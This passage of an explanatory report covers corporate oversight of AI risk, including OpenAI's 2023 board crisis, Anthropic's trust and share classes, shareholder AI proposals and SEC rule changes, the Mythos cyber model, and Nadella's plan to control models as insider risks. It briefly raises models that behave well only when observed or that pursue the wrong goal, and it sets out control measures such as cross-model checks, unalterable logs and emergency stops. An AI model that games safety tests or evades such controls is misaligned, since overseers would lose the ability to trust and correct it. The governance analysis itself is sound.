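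All these questions are about how fast companies adopt AI, not about catastrophic risk. But the surveys do give reason to doubt that boards are more cautious about AI when they pay more attention to it. A board may discuss AI at every meeting because it wants the company to use more of it.

### What a count of published policies misses

Just Capital's August 2026 review of the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest US public companies, was based on company disclosures rather than a survey of leaders. Only 10% of the companies disclosed a policy on preventing harm from AI, and 14% disclosed one on human oversight.

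A count like this can miss companies that have strict internal rules but don't publish them, and include companies whose managers have never read their published principles. The words "preventing harm" could refer to a rule against biased hiring software or a plan for keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists. The count also gives a restaurant chain the same weight as Microsoft, and it left out Anthropic, which was still a private company that August.

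Board minutes would be much better evidence of oversight. Shareholders who want to bring an oversight claim can ask a Delaware company for its internal records, which is how the Blue Bell plaintiff learned how little the directors had discussed food safety. Blue Bell would have passed a check for policies, because it had written safety manuals for its staff. But outsiders rarely see minutes, and nobody could collect them for 1,000 companies.

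### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

The boards of AI developers have to deal with catastrophic risk, which most other boards can leave to someone else. Two of these developers gave their directors unusual powers for this reason. OpenAI's board was bound by a non-profit mission and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Sam Altman had helped design this structure, which would let the company build powerful AI without commercial pressure.

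In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that it had lost confidence in him. The decision threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, campaigned for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Altman was chief executive again five days after the dismissal, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

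OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Nearly all of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, so the board risked controlling a company with almost no researchers. The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, although some may have trusted him more than the directors, who had explained very little about their decision.

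The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety oversight than people often assume, because the board did not accuse Sam Altman of planning to release a dangerous model. It shows that investors and staff could reverse a board's decision to remove a popular chief executive when the board barely explained its reasons. They might have reacted differently if the board had delayed a product, or published test results that also alarmed the company's researchers.

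While OpenAI was in turmoil, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. This was good news for investors but a slightly awkward promise for a company with a safety mission, since one purpose of an independent board is to be able to remove a chief executive it no longer trusts.

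### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the original design as a "modest experiment". A supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees' power, and the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

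By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust was part of a more complicated structure with five classes of shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets them out as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |
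| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters only |

This structure protects the board from outside investors much better than an ordinary one would. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that public shareholders, even together, could not replace the directors or outvote the founders in a general vote. The prospectus also warns public shareholders that the arrangement may lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

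The trust is weaker against people inside the company. If the trustees wanted to delay a model and Amodei refused, they could not dismiss him directly. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to order the delay or appoint a new chief executive, or replace those directors with others who would. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so in a dispute with Amodei that power would lie with his co-founders, who include his sister, and his staff. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, so they would not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did to get their way.

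Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but calls it a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Some of its members' backgrounds fit that description. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, is a former justice of California's Supreme Court with long experience in international affairs (Anthropic, 2026). People with these backgrounds are well qualified to notice a conflict of interest, but they may find it harder to judge whether a model has really passed a safety test or has only learned to behave well when observed.

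KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known as an AI researcher, although Narasimhan's work at Novartis should have taught him something about testing dangerous products before selling them. KSL also reports that because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

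### Whether a safety mandate can hold

Supporters of a safety mandate can point out that directors without one have no duty to consider most of the harm an AI disaster would do. They might choose to consider it anyway, but shareholders could replace them for it. A public benefit corporation obliges its directors to weigh harm to others, and a trust that picks the directors protects them from shareholders who would lose money. OpenAI's board failed, but it did something an ordinary board would hardly have dared to do.

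Sceptics reply that legal power has little effect when everyone the company depends on has a reason to resist. According to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's prospectus lists computing contracts of $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, which the company must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. During a long halt, Anthropic would still owe that money while its revenue fell, and employees' shares would lose value. Researchers who disagreed with the halt could also take their knowledge to a rival within weeks.

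The sceptics are probably right that a board could not enforce a long halt or the removal of a popular founder, but they are less convincing about smaller decisions, such as holding a model back for two months of further tests. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could afford such a delay. Many of its staff joined because they worry about AI, and they might support directors who showed them why the tests were necessary. OpenAI's directors did not give their staff that kind of explanation when they removed Sam Altman in 2023.

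## Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders who think a board is neglecting AI can file a shareholder proposal, a short public request that the company's other shareholders can vote on. The company prints the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends out before its annual meeting. Filing a proposal counts as engagement in a small way because it takes time and some legal work, whereas voting for one takes almost no effort.

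### How a proposal reaches the ballot

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires companies to print proposals from shareholders who meet its conditions. A shareholder who has held $2,000 of stock for three years can file. Gensler (2022), then the SEC's chair, explained in *Statement on Proposed Amendments to Rule 14a-8* that the agency adopted the first version of the rule in 1942 and that the rule now gives companies 13 grounds for leaving a proposal out. For example, a company may refuse a proposal that it has already carried out or one that deals with its ordinary business.

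Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement usually asked SEC staff for a "no-action" letter. If the staff agreed that the company had legal grounds, they said they would not recommend enforcement action. If they disagreed, the company normally included the proposal.

Shareholder proposals rarely bind the board, even when they win a majority. State law gives directors the authority to run the company, so shareholders word nearly all proposals as requests. Directors who ignore a majority may lose votes in their next election, but that is little threat at a company whose founders control most of the votes.

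A proposal can win concessions without a majority, or even without a vote. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, withdrew AI proposals at Disney and Comcast after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of the technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*. Vote tallies therefore understate what shareholders obtain, because they omit such deals.

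Minority support also determines whether a proposal can be resubmitted. A company may refuse one that won less than 5% of the votes cast the first time, 15% the second time or 25% after that, if the votes fell within five years. A large minority can embarrass managers too. After a 2024 vote at Meta on AI and misinformation, a campaigner from the advocacy group Open MIC said in Sustainable Investor's *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes* that the result showed management it had to deal with the issue. Campaigners have a reason to describe a defeat this way, so a better test of the vote's effect is whether the company then changes anything.

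### From Microsoft to the 2026 season

The first AI proposal, in 2019, concerned Amazon's facial recognition software. The consulting firm FTI counted seven AI proposals in 2023 and 16 in 2024, according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024).

Microsoft's shareholders voted on one of the best-known shareholder proposals on AI on 7 December 2023. Arjuna Capital, an activist investor, had proposed that the company report annually on the risks from misinformation that its AI might create or spread. Krist Novoselic, the former bassist of Nirvana, presented the proposal and accused Microsoft of releasing the technology without proper guardrails. The proposal won 21% of the vote, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*.

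Apple's vote followed in February 2024. The AFL-CIO asked the company to disclose how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but the SEC did not allow it. The union federation was worried about layoffs from automation, among other things, and an Apple shop worker who had helped start a union drive read the proposal to the meeting, according to *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024). The proposal won more than 36% of the vote, the best result of any at that meeting (Grogan-Fenn, 2026, *Apple Shareholders Stunted*).

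The proposal at Apple was supported by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and Legal & General, then Apple's eighth- and tenth-largest shareholders, according to MacRumors' *Major Shareholders Planning to Force Apple to Reveal Use of AI* (2024). Many big investors have also published what they expect of companies on AI. Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, a review for the voting adviser ISS, describes a coalition for ethical AI whose members managed more than $8.5 trillion in February 2024. Many institutions ask companies to follow the AI principles of UNESCO or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These documents call for accountable boards, openness and checks on risk. An investor can endorse all of that and still vote against a particular proposal, and a coalition's total assets don't measure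 its votes at any one company.

No AI proposal in the 2026 season came close to Apple's result. In *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026) counted 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%, and none passed. Their 2024 count is lower than FTI's 16, probably because there is no agreed definition of an AI proposal. Hong's definition is broad enough to include proposals that never mention AI, provided the company's strategy depends on it.

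*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. This does not necessarily mean that investors are less concerned, since Just Capital's April 2026 survey found 62% of them highly concerned about AI safety. The average also depends on which proposals are filed. A 2026 proposal for a workers' council on AI at Amazon won 0.001%, which lowers the average even if no one has changed their mind. Hong notes that support for environmental and social proposals in general has fallen too. Repeated votes on the same request are more useful comparisons. Support for a proposal on AI and climate goals at Amazon went from 20.1% in 2025 to 18.4% in 2026, while support for a proposal on AI training data at Alphabet hardly changed.

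### What shareholders asked for

At Meta and Alphabet, as at Microsoft, shareholders filed proposals on misinformation. Shareholders also asked where companies get the data they use to train their models, and whether they take it without permission. Other investors asked how Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would keep their climate promises while building data centres. One of these investors, Trillium Asset Management, told Insurance Journal (2026) that the AI race might undermine those promises just when long-term decisions mattered most.

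Proposals on board oversight usually asked for a committee with formal responsibility for AI. Tulipshare, an activist investor, proposed one at Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate Warren Buffett ran. The Star's *Berkshire shareholder calls for AI oversight panel* (2025) reports that Tulipshare cited data leaks, invasions of privacy, disrupted business and human rights abuses. Only 3.56% voted for the proposal, according to PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*.

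None of the published lists of proposal topics includes loss of control. Hong's review lists 13 topics, including child safety, water, targeted advertising and "weapons development". In 2026 Zepralka and colleagues found new requests on military uses of AI and on automation. Weapons come closest to catastrophic risk, but a proposal about how an army uses a company's software mainly concerns the customer's conduct and doesn't address whether the developer can control its own model.

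Material on misinformation proposals sometimes uses the language of catastrophe, so keyword searches could mislead. Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* mentions existential risk in its headline but describes proposals on misinformation. The misinformation proposal in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) quotes a reviewer on disinformation "on a catastrophic scale" and mentions an "existential threat", but the threat is to generative AI as a business. It also quotes a US senator who complained that a Google model had invented criminal allegations about her and told the company to shut it down "until you can control it".

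SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Canadian group that files shareholder proposals on behalf of pension funds, lists "control of technologies" among its economy-wide concerns. The phrase appears between intellectual property and economic productivity, so it may well refer to who owns AI rather than whether anyone can stop it.

One good reason for the gap is that shareholders need to persuade other investors that a problem threatens the company's value, which is much easier to do for a lawsuit over false statements than for human extinction. Another is that many of those who file proposals are unions, church funds and ethical investors that have long campaigned on labour, human rights and climate. In addition, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private companies throughout the 2026 season, so Rule 14a-8 did not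 apply to them. Anthropic's new public shareholders may now file proposals, but the co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which would be enough to defeat them.

### Alphabet's vote, step by step

Alphabet has dual-class shares, a structure that gives insiders more votes per share than other owners. Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares, which don't trade on the market, carry ten. A third class has no vote at all. The proxy statement gives the numbers for April 2026:

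- Class A had 5,823,665,113 shares and the same number of votes.
- Class B had 835,779,041 shares and 8,357,790,410 votes, or 58.9% of the total.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together held 52.7% of the votes, so any proposal they opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

On 5 June 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked Alphabet for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data improperly in its AI. The proposal received about 1.51 billion of roughly 12.37 billion votes, or 12.21%, counting abstentions. Glass Lewis gives 12.3% because it leaves out abstentions, but under Alphabet's rules an abstention counts as a vote against.

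*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the vote totals that the company filed with the SEC, estimates support among outside shareholders by removing the Class B votes. It assumes that holders cast every Class B vote and followed the board's advice to vote no. Class B would then account for 67.56% of all votes cast, and outside shareholders for 32.44%. The 12.21% of votes in favor would all have come from outside shareholders, putting their support at about 37.6% (12.21 / 32.44).

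| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Share of all votes | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data use | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Climate goals, given data centres' power use | 7.33% | 22.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Water use in AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |
| One vote per share (not about AI) | 31.10% | 95.9% |

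The analysis calls its method conservative, but for shareholder proposals the method gives the highest outside support that the vote totals allow. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class. If some Class B holders didn't vote, more of the votes against must have come from Class A, and outside support was lower. Directors and executive officers held 92.2% of Class B. If none of the other Class B holders had voted, outside support for the data proposal would have been about 32%, and if some of them had voted yes, it would have been lower still.

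Dual-class shares make outside support for the AI proposals look much lower than it was, but they didn't cause the defeats. Even on the most generous estimate, most outside shareholders rejected each one. The founders' votes did defeat the proposal for equal voting rights, which almost all outside shareholders seem to have wanted, so Alphabet's investors were evidently willing to vote against the board when they had a reason to.

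Alphabet's shareholders may not vote on the data use proposal again for a while. It won 12.31% in 2025 and 12.21% in 2026, below the 15% it needed at its second vote, so Alphabet could refuse it under the present rule, although the analysis concludes that it can return in 2027. Founders' votes also count towards the threshold, so a proposal can be kept off the ballot even if more than a third of outside shareholders support it.

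### Do companies already do what shareholders ask?

Boards usually reply that a new report would duplicate what the company already publishes. Microsoft dismissed the 2023 proposal as unnecessary because its programme against misinformation was "longstanding and effective", according to Intelligize's *AI Safety at Corporations a Concern for Biden, Shareholders*. Meta and Alphabet gave similar replies in 2024, and Alphabet used the word "unnecessary" again in 2026.

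The reply is partly convincing on misinformation. Alphabet publishes technical descriptions of its models, a risk assessment under European law and a yearly report on responsible AI. It also works with outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. Another report by the company would add little. But the 2026 proposal asked for a third party to assess what more Alphabet could do, and Alphabet's own reports can't provide that.

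The reply is weaker on data. Alphabet told shareholders it keeps detailed records of the sources and uses of its AI data. Those records help its staff comply with the law, but the proposal asked for a public account of the risks and of how well the company's safeguards work, which outsiders can't get from internal records.

The arguments over board oversight are more evenly balanced. SHARE, acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter. The board replied that all its directors oversee AI and pointed to the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. That committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI "as needed".

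*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the new committee as the one change that a shareholder proposal might have prompted. That is hard to believe given the proposal, in which SHARE complained that in the same month Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties, where they had been since 2020. SHARE was therefore objecting to the reorganisation that the board offered as an answer. The phrase "as needed" also leaves open how often the committee, which met only once in 2025, will discuss AI.

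Still, shareholders had reasons to vote no. Glass Lewis suggests that investors don't like to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that audit committees may already have too much to do. Alphabet already had a committee that could take on AI, and most investors would leave the choice of committee to directors. A formal assignment would mainly help outsiders check that somebody was receiving reports, as the duty of oversight requires.

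Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, responded more bluntly to another SHARE proposal, which asked it to pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. The board called this a "solution in search of a problem" and accused SHARE of applying a generic template to very different companies. Shareholders rejected the proposal on 16 June 2026 (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). SHARE had expected to lose because Shopify also has dual-class shares and its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, had obtained 40% of the voting power in 2022.

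Shopify's complaint is partly fair, since a general pledge wouldn't tell its managers which practice to change. But AI is clearly relevant to Shopify, which builds tools for shopping inside chatbots and judges employees partly on their use of AI. SHARE might have done better to ask about one of those practices. In Canada, too, talks sometimes achieved more than votes. MÉDAC, a Quebec investors' group, asked 14 companies to sign the federal government's AI code of conduct. It lost nine votes and withdrew some of its other proposals after discussions with the companies.

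An accusation of micromanagement is harder to justify when a proposal asks only for a report. Apple made that accusation when it tried to exclude a Tulipshare proposal from its 2026 ballot. Tulipshare wanted Apple to explain how AI and data centres might affect its long-term energy strategy, which would have left every decision about energy to Apple. Tulipshare withdrew the proposal, and Apple's shareholders had no AI proposal to vote on for the first time since 2023.

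*AI Proxy Wars* (Rinkerman, 2025) studies three proposals that arguably sought far-reaching insight into companies' AI policies. A company may reasonably fear that such detail would help competitors, but the proposals at Alphabet on data and misinformation allowed it to leave out proprietary information. The complaint of intrusiveness better fits SHARE's request to rewrite a committee's charter, which would have prescribed how the board organises its work.

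### The SEC's retreat

The SEC has made it easier for companies to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot, and now wants to abolish the rule that requires companies to include them. In February 2025, its staff issued guidance that gave companies more room to argue that a proposal interfered with ordinary business. In *Statement on Staff Legal Bulletin 14M*, SEC commissioner Crenshaw (2025) objected that the change came mid-season, when most shareholders could no longer rewrite their proposals. She named AI among the subjects affected.

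On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all no-action requests for the coming season. They cited the backlog from a long government shutdown and said companies already had plenty of guidance (SEC, 2025). A company could still get a letter of "no objection" if it stated it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, but the staff didn't check whether that was true. In August 2026 they stopped sending even those letters. Companies that leave out a proposal must still explain their reasons to the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before filing the proxy statement (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). Shareholders who disagree can go to court, and six did in the 2026 season.

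SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. He pointed to the small number of lawsuits and to exclusions in line with earlier years. Zepralka and colleagues also found no large rise in the rate of exclusion. But they reported that submissions fell from 951 to about 789, and shareholders who expect a company to exclude their proposal may not file at all.

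Amazon's record gives another reason for doubt, because a stable average across all companies can hide a large change at the few where shareholders file most of the AI proposals. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals, on AI and other subjects. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote, including one on AI's energy demand that won 20.1%. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Glass Lewis thinks the lack of SEC review had a significant effect at Amazon.

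On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own rules would then determine which proposals appear in the proxy statement. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues mainly that Congress never gave the agency the power to make such a rule. It also argues that the rule has discouraged states from developing their own and forces federal officials to make judgments about state law. The SEC estimates that rescission would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. The savings would be trivial for Alphabet but noticeable for a small company that receives several proposals.

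A related change would affect proposals that shareholders present at a meeting but that are not on the company's voting card. Management could cast another shareholder's vote on these proposals unless that shareholder ticked a box to refuse, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026). Many small investors would probably not notice the box.

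Opponents of abolishing Rule 14a-8, the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, include state treasurers, pension funds and James McRitchie, who earlier sued Meta's directors over harm to the wider economy. *Investors Mobilize to Defend Rule 14a-8* (2026) calls proposals an early-warning system and predicts more lawsuits without the rule. Lewis (2026), in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, argues that abolishing it would destabilise American corporate governance. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, objects that the SEC estimated the costs of proposals in dollars but not the benefits, and that boards can often change a company's rules without asking shareholders.

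McRitchie cites research in which companies gained about 1.3% in value when a governance proposal passed. This is decent evidence for keeping the rule, but it has little bearing on AI proposals, because none has passed and most aren't about shareholders' rights. The case for AI proposals is that they produce information and private agreements, as at Disney and Comcast, but no one has estimated what those are worth. The SEC's legal argument is that Congress never authorised the rule. If that is right, the rule is unlawful however useful it is, and courts may have to decide.

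The public comment period closed on 20 November 2026, and McRitchie thinks the final vote could come before the 2027 season. Until then the rule remains in force. Alphabet's deadline for 2027 proposals is 25 December, so shareholders may have to file before they know whether the company will have to print their proposals.

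## Security, purchasing and insurance

Managers continually decide which AI to buy, what to let it do and which losses to insure. These decisions usually cost money, so they count more clearly as engagement than an annual shareholder vote or a survey answer. Most of them concern enterprise risk. In 2026, however, cybersecurity gave banks and other companies that deploy AI a reason to worry about what other people could do with the newest frontier models.

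### Mythos and the banks

In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, which the company described in a draft announcement as posing unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Investors sold software and financial shares heavily, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic confirmed in April that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to.

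Anthropic released Mythos only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before criminals obtained something similar. It named eleven outside partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

On 7 April Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They called the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, among others. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Some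 people who described the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks the same week.

JPMorgan was the only bank among the named partners, but others began testing Mythos within days, with the US government's encouragement (The Star, *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing*, 2026). Anthropic also promised British financial institutions access, according to The Paypers. In May, Anthropic changed its confidentiality terms so that partners could share what they found with community and regional banks outside the programme (American Banker, *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*). Congressman Josh Gottheimer praised the decision, arguing that a large organisation with access should be free to warn smaller ones that run the same systems.

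By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. If that is even roughly right, repairing the flaws reduces a danger much larger than any partner's own losses. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck. The company also expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which would end the defenders' head start.

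Dimon said on 15 July that the risks from Mythos were a "real issue" and that the government was handling them. He wanted controls on access to such models, and told a defence and innovation summit in Pennsylvania that "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos", as Sharma and Dey reported for Reuters. That month he also urged people to be calmer about AI and jobs. The missile comparison concerns large-scale misuse, which is much closer to catastrophic risk than anything he had said about employment. JPMorgan already had the model, so controls on other people's access would have done the bank little harm.

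From July, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, personally asked other chief executives to join an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan had helped to found. The alliance contacted more than 40 companies in industries including banking, energy, water, telecommunications and transport. Members would share information about how they use AI, what could go wrong and which safeguards they need, according to CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. In August the alliance had no results to disclose, and it aimed to have the new structure working by the end of the year.

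Financial regulators asked a lot of banks but mostly avoided new rules. In May the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, issued a statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They wanted boards to understand frontier AI risks, and firms to prepare for weaknesses in their suppliers' software and consider whether they had appropriate insurance. In a note at the end, they said they did not intend any of this as a new expectation. The European Central Bank was firmer and gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks.

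British supervisors also encouraged the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, a separate system that can take over if attackers compromise the main one. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that such systems are expensive to build and maintain. They would help whether the attacker was a criminal, a government or an AI agent that nobody controlled, so a bank can justify the expense without deciding how likely each one is.

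### Two weeks without a model

In mid-June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter a version of the same technology with more safeguards for general use. The government feared that hostile users could get round those safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. The government relaxed the controls two weeks later, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

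Business customers had lost a product because of a dispute they were not party to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that any similar restriction in future could also apply to internal tools and agents that automatically send requests to the model. A company might then have to stop some of its foreign staff from using software it had built itself.

John Bailey, who advises America's AI Deployer Council, a new group of large AI users, worries about a "kill switch". If a developer or a government abruptly shuts down a model after a safety incident, it could endanger companies that have built the model into critical systems (Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). His concern is reasonable, but it also implies that the more hospitals, airlines and banks depend on one model, the harder it becomes to switch that model off when it is dangerous.

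A deployer that keeps a second supplier, or can go back to doing the work by hand, protects its own revenue and makes an emergency shutdown less disruptive for everybody else. Spending on such backups therefore addresses catastrophic risk as well as enterprise risk, even if the company is thinking only about its own business. Supervisors in the euro zone have asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps in October, according to Khaleej Times.

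### What buyers ask of developers

Besides preparing for failures, large customers could refuse to buy a model until its developer shared safety test results, or require the developer to tell them about every serious incident. Contracts are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence on how often customers do either.

FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched the Deployer Council in November 2026. Bailey told Mills that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. Few customers have more bargaining power than these seven companies. If they often feel uninformed about incidents, either they haven't asked for incident reports in their contracts or developers have refused. Smaller companies have probably done no better, although some developers may share the information voluntarily.

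American bank examiners have begun to look at such contracts. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. It covers whether a contract settles who pays when an AI tool causes harm, and whether the supplier must warn the bank before changing how the tool works, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). Such warnings matter because a supplier can add AI to an old product without the bank noticing. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) A bank that wants better terms can now tell its supplier that an examiner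 may ask about them.

Buyers have other concerns that compete with safety. In July several technology executives and venture capitalists warned that companies were giving too much away to the AI labs they buy from, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said companies were paying for AI twice (Nolan 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). Purchasing managers with limited time to negotiate may well focus on who can use the company's data rather than on safety.

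It is even harder to tell whether a developer's safety record affects its sales. Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year, but customers may have bought its models because of the company's reputation for safety or because the models were good at programming. In one well-documented case, a developer's limits on the use of its models counted against it, though the customer was a government rather than a business. Bove recounts that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Better evidence would be a contract that makes payment depend on a safety test, or a large customer that publicly changes supplier after an incident.

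### Nadella's advice to treat models as insiders

A deployer that can't learn much about a model can still limit what the model can do. Nadella argued this on 10 October 2026 in his essay "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". Security teams already plan for a trusted employee turning hostile or falling under someone else's control. Nadella thinks companies should plan for AI models in the same way, because anyone capable who has access to important systems can make mistakes or come under attack. He added that models are not necessarily malicious (Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes the passage).

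His central proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven principles for doing this. Suppose a manufacturer applies these to an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The manufacturer decides which accounts the agent can reach, and the agent can't raise its own spending limit. A second model from a different developer checks any large payment. Each action leaves a record that the agent can't alter, and auditors rely on that record rather than on the agent's own account. The manufacturer keeps testing the whole arrangement, including with unusual requests and simulated attacks. An authorised employee can stop the agent halfway through a task. If something goes wrong, the manufacturer promptly tells the people affected.

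This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know what the model is actually trying to do. Nadella notes that engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to particular lines of code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data. The same controls would limit the damage from an accidental error, an outside attack or a model pursuing the wrong goal.

These checks also take up some of the time that companies buy agents to save. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the problem, and a tired employee approving hundreds of payments a day may not. Under the OCC's framework, a person who merely clicks "approve" doesn't count as oversight. The framework puts agents that make payments by themselves in the highest of four risk levels, and internal tools that never touch customer data in the lowest. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory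 Framework* adds that banks should consider how they would suspend a system and reverse its harmful actions.

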